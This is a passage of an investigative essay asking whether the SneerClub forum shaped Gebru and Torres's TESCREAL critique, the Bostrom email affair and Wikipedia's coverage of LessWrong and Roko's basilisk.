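SneerClub had little to do with this. Gerard was working on RationalWiki's articles about the basilisk and neoreaction before the subreddit existed. Sandifer thanked him for his research, and her book provides no evidence that forum threads contributed anything. Other Wikipedia editors often took his side, but TracingWoodgrains thinks people with similar interests and opinions would do so without any conspiracy.

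### The articles in 2026

Wikipedia's LessWrong article now covers the site's history, its users and its part in the growth of effective altruism, with a short passage on neoreaction. The survey figure is back, sourced to an academic book on the far right. An editor consulted that book in October 2020, so the figure may have returned before the ban, and well before TracingWoodgrains wrote in 2024 that the article was still largely as Gerard had shaped it. The introduction still lists the basilisk and neoreaction among the subjects for which the site has been criticized, along with the Zizians, an offshoot group later linked to several killings. Editors were still adding sources in late November 2026.

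Roko's Basilisk has its own Wikipedia article, which cites LessWrong's wiki twelve times and Slate ten times. One LessWrong commenter thought Wikipedia's article about the site had improved from "horrendous" to "kind of reasonable (though still not great)", but was now annoyed by another article, on the rationalists. That article lists the basilisk among the ideas that rationalists commonly regard as too dangerous to spread.

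## Torres, Gebru and TESCREAL: dates, citations and the authors' own accounts

In April 2024 the online journal First Monday published "The TESCREAL bundle", a paper in which Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres attack many of the people SneerClub makes fun of. Neither needed SneerClub to discover these people, because Torres had worked among them for years and Gebru kept running into them as an AI researcher. They could still have picked up a quotation or an argument from SneerClub, and the best places to look for evidence of this are the documents they relied on and the order of events.

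### Seven movements and a family tree

The acronym has eight letters for seven movements because effective altruism takes up two. Transhumanists want to use technology to radically enhance human beings, perhaps until they become a new, "posthuman" species. Extropianism, the first organized version of transhumanism, started in the late 1980s and had a strong libertarian streak. Singularitarians expect a self-improving AI to far surpass human intelligence. Modern cosmists, led by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, hope our descendants will spread through space and re-engineer the universe. The other three movements are rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

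Gebru and Torres ask why so many companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do more or less any intellectual task. They argue that the values behind this goal come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement. Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarizes the argument on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

Twentieth-century eugenicists tried to improve the population by encouraging some people to have children and discouraging or preventing others. A few, including the biologist Julian Huxley, hoped for something better than human. According to Globaia's summary of the paper, Huxley popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Genetic engineering later offered a way to pursue the same hope without controlling who had children, and the Extropians took it up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom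 and Eliezer Yudkowsky were active Extropians in the 1990s, before they became leading writers on the dangers of AI. Goertzel, who helped write the first book on AGI, wanted to create a "transhuman AGI" that would succeed humanity.

This genealogy is not enough to prove the argument. Some early campaigners for birth control were also eugenicists, but hardly anyone who takes the pill today shares their reasons. Gebru and Torres therefore also need to show that the old attitudes survived, and some of their evidence comes from an essay that Torres published in January 2023. They also make an argument about safety that doesn't depend on their claims about eugenics. Engineers can test a machine built for a particular job by checking whether it does that job, but nobody can properly test an AGI because nobody has defined what it is supposed to do.

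### An acronym to save space

Torres and Gebru explained the origin of "TESCREAL" at a live event in 2023, which Truthdig transcribed as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. Gebru had approached Torres about a paper on how eugenics influenced the push for AGI. They found that they could hardly mention anyone without a long digression. Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist and former Extropian who expected the singularity, worked closely with Goertzel, had ties to the rationalists and effective altruists, and had helped to found longtermism. Explaining all this for each person made the paper unmanageable, so they needed a shorter term.

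Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, took credit for the word, while Truthdig's publisher credited both Torres and Gebru. Neither account mentions SneerClub. People don't always mention where they got an idea, but this explanation is plausible because TESCREAL is an unlikely word to choose for its sound. Torres joked at the event that it might have to get "even clunkier" to include a newer movement that wants to speed up AI.

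The acronym suits Bostrom but can be unfair to people who belong to only one of the movements. It puts an effective altruist who gives a tenth of their salary to buy malaria nets in the same group as Goertzel, who looks forward to "spacetime engineering". Critics call this guilt by association. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questioned whether the label is informative. Torres had criticized Yudkowsky for arguing that torturing one person is better than putting dust specks in the eyes of an unimaginably large number of people. Brennan replied that analytic philosophy is full of repugnant thought experiments, and suspected that Torres really objected to this style of philosophy.

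Gebru's experience slightly supports the critics. She had known effective altruists for more than a decade, but she didn't know what cosmism was until she and Torres were reading for the paper.

Torres answers that the overlaps are real and matter most among the most influential people. In Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, Torres acknowledged that some effective altruists and longtermists don't hold the views the essay condemns, but argued that some of the most influential members express, promote or at least tolerate them. Torres also thinks that the people rushing to build AGI and the people who fear it will kill everyone mostly want the same future, with digital minds and space colonies, but disagree about the odds of surviving to reach it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen seemed happy with the label and called himself a "TESCREAList" in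 his Twitter profile for a while, though he may have been joking.

This is a decent defence of the acronym as a description of a small, well-connected group, but it doesn't make the acronym a good guide to what any particular effective altruist believes.

### Two critics with their own histories

Torres had reasons to think about the end of the world long before SneerClub existed. According to the encyclopedia article *Émile P. Torres*, they grew up in a fundamentalist evangelical family that talked a lot about the Rapture, and they trace their interest in the end of the world to that upbringing. They later became an atheist. Torres told Sirius in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* that they came across transhumanism in the mid-2000s and were "really critical of it" at first. The second paper they published was a critique of transhumanism.

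Then Torres changed their mind and joined the movement. They wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, and published books about threats to human survival in 2016 and 2017. Torres says the institute pushed them out and took down their writing after they turned against it. They considered themselves a longtermist until about 2019, but by October 2021 they had turned completely against longtermism. Their essay discussed on MetaFilter under the title *mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life* (2021) described it as "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today".

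SneerClub was active throughout this second change of mind, so it could have played a part. Torres used Reddit at least once, to ask the longtermist philosopher William MacAskill a hostile question in a public Q&A, and complained that somebody quickly deleted it. But plenty of people use Reddit without reading SneerClub, and Torres had other reasons to leave. They had doubted transhumanism from the start and had fallen out with an institution near the centre of the movement. In this respect Torres resembles the disillusioned Slate Star Codex readers who ended up on SneerClub, but Torres took their complaints to magazines.

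Gebru dates her dislike of effective altruism even earlier. At the 2023 event she said that somebody had described the idea to her more than ten years before, and that using data to decide where to give money had "rubbed me the wrong way". It seemed abstract and cut off from the people around the giver. Around the same time, an acquaintance back from an effective altruism conference reported that Peter Thiel had told the audience to work on AI to save the world. The acquaintance explained that even a minuscule chance of preventing extinction outweighed everything else because so many people might live in the future, an argument Gebru thought was ridiculous.

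If she has the dates about right, both conversations took place before SneerClub began. People can exaggerate how early they became skeptical, but she also gave a practical reason for speaking up later. For years she could ignore effective altruists because they were marginal in her field. Then they began funding large AI companies, including Anthropic, and she felt that they were stopping her from doing her job.

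Gebru published her main complaint, about effective altruism's influence on AI safety, in a Wired essay in November 2022, before the acronym TESCREAL was public. Torres explained the acronym in a Twitter thread in March 2023, and by June several news outlets had used or looked into it. The First Monday paper came out in April 2024.

She also doesn't sound like someone who would browse SneerClub for pleasure. Its members read about ideas like re-engineering the universe for fun, but she said she reads Goertzel's writing on the subject only when she absolutely has to.

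### The email from 1996

The most damaging document in Torres's January 2023 essay was an email Bostrom sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, when he was a 23-year-old graduate student. In it, he wrote that he believed Black people were less intelligent than white people, and spelled out a racial slur to show how he thought most people would interpret the claim.

Torres wrote that they "happened to come across" the email sometime in 2022 and worried at first that it might be fake. They contacted everyone in the original discussion, and one person confirmed that Bostrom had written it. Torres also asked Anders Sandberg, a longtime collaborator of Bostrom's whom they knew from conferences. Sandberg replied that the email was probably authentic and then, Torres believes, warned Bostrom.

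On January 9, 2023, Bostrom posted an apology. He said he had heard that "somebody has been digging through the archives of the Extropians listserv" and that he wanted to get ahead of a smear campaign. He called his use of the slur repulsive. Torres found the apology sloppy and evasive, especially because Bostrom left it to others to debate whether genes contribute to differences between groups. Oxford University investigated, and in August it told Bostrom "we do not consider you to be a racist" and accepted his apology as sincere.

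Bostrom and Torres disagree about almost everything in this affair, but neither mentioned SneerClub. Bostrom had only heard about the matter secondhand, and "happened to come across" could cover a link that somebody posted or sent. A SneerClub thread quoting the email before 2023 would make that possibility much more plausible. Even then, Torres did the checking, and the steps that turned an old email into a scandal relied on Torres's own acquaintances in the movement, whom a forum of outsiders couldn't have provided.

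Gebru also worked from the email itself. Later in 2023 the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio cited Bostrom in an article about rogue AI, and Gebru responded by posting the passage along with complaints about Bostrom's later work. One reader thanked her for digging up the dirt, although Torres had found the email months earlier, Bostrom had published it himself, and everyone involved had been open about this.

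### Racism and eugenics

SneerClub and Torres overlap most in the charge of racism and eugenics, but the charge is older than both. Globaia's summary of the paper mentions messages from 1996, about twenty years before the subreddit opened, in which some Extropians worried that the media would brand transhumanists as racists, neo-Nazis and supporters of a new eugenics.

Torres's evidence comes largely from published work by Bostrom and his colleagues. In 2002 Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures" among the risks to humanity's future, meaning that less intellectually talented people might have more children than others. He and Sandberg returned to the subject in a 2017 book chapter. Torres looked up one of the studies they cited and found that it compared the test scores of Black and white people. In another chapter, Sandberg and the philosopher Julian Savulescu took figures on IQ and poverty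 from *The Bell Curve*, which Charles Murray co-wrote. Torres seems to have already known the academic literature on existential risk and gone back through it with a new question. At the live event Torres said much the same, describing their surprise at how often such attitudes turned up once they started looking.

Some of the evidence is much weaker than the rest. Torres includes a passage in which Yudkowsky answered a request to design a eugenics program, but admits that it was a fictional exercise. MacAskill's suggestion that cloned scientists could keep progress going has nothing to do with race. Weak examples like these are not evidence of SneerClub's influence, because a critic working alone can also include too many.

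Torres's omissions are more useful evidence. If Torres had learned about the rationalists mainly from Gerard, Gerard's two favourite subjects, neoreaction and Roko's basilisk, should be prominent in the essay. It mentions neither of them, nor Curtis Yarvin, Gerard, Sandifer, RationalWiki or SneerClub. Neoreaction isn't one of the seven parts of TESCREAL, although including it would have made the groups look much worse. The acronym instead includes cosmism and extropianism, which matter a great deal in the history of transhumanism and were never Gerard's main concern.

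#### The passages about Scott Alexander

Torres comes close to Gerard's subject matter in a few paragraphs about Scott Alexander, quoting a private 2014 email in which Alexander called "human biodiversity" "probably partially correct" and begged the recipient never to tell anyone. The phrase refers to the belief that groups of people differ in traits like intelligence for genetic reasons. The email had leaked before Torres wrote, and SneerClub members may have passed it around. One of Alexander's defenders objected that outsiders didn't know the email's context and that it didn't say what his critics claimed.

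The leaked email is a shared source, a document that two critics can both use without either having learned of it from the other. Anyone who followed the arguments about Alexander could have seen it. As far as anyone has shown, Torres quoted it accurately enough, so there is no copied mistake from which to trace where they found it.

Torres wrote that Alexander had "publicly aligned himself with Murray". Cade Metz had made the same claim in the New York Times two years earlier, also using the words "aligned himself". Torres also left out the context that Aaronson had accused Metz of omitting. Together, the shared wording and omission suggest that Torres got the claim from Metz, although the phrase is ordinary enough that two writers could have chosen it independently.

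If so, Gerard may have indirectly influenced Torres's essay through the material he said he sent Metz. But nobody has shown that this material included the Murray claim, and Metz could have found Alexander's post himself. The influence would also account for only one sentence. Torres could have deleted it and kept the rest of the case against Alexander, including a post on Astral Codex Ten in which Alexander argued that "dysgenics is real", though probably too slow to be a catastrophe.

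### Cults and religion

Gerard made the charge of cult-like behaviour first, with his early "personality cult" remark. Torres and Gebru make a related complaint about how effective altruists treat intelligence, but they got it from Carla Zoe Cremer, a former effective altruist. Torres quotes her description of a community where some members show their humility by announcing how much less intelligent they are than their leaders. The First Monday paper also uses her account of a scoring system that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested. The system would have subtracted points for an average IQ of 100 and added points only for an IQ above 120.

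A former member's account of a scoring system is better evidence than an outsider's joke about a cult. The accusation is also narrower, since a group can be snobbish about IQ without being a cult.

The comparison between AI doom and religion has a longer history, and Torres, who grew up hearing about the Rapture, hardly needed John Gray or the forum to suggest it. Their 2016 book, *The End*, covered religious and secular ideas of the apocalypse, and they wrote it while they still belonged to the movement they now compare to a religion. In the June 2023 essay at Truthdig, they described longtermists' hopes for AGI as a "paradise among the stars", which is harsher language than they would have used in 2016.

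### The deleted page and the TREACLES

TracingWoodgrains went through three decades of Gerard's online history and reported one direct encounter with Torres, which was unfriendly. After deleting Torres's Wikipedia page, Gerard locked it so that only administrators could recreate it. In another edit he said he was removing "spam promotion" of Torres, whose article Wikipedia had just deleted for the fourth time.

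This makes a long-standing alliance between them unlikely. It doesn't rule out a friendlier relationship later, especially if Gerard deleted the page while Torres was still promoting books about existential risk from inside the movement. No SneerClub posts by Torres or Gebru are known, nor are any public exchanges between them and the forum's regulars. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people can post under other names and many readers never post.

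There is better evidence that SneerClub borrowed from Torres and Gebru. "TREACLES", an anagram of "TESCREAL", was in the awful.systems sidebar by autumn 2024, more than a year after Torres explained the original acronym in public. Under the rules there, posts about the AI business were welcome if they had enough to do with "the AI doom from the TREACLES". SneerClub had gone for years without a single word for all its targets before adopting this one.
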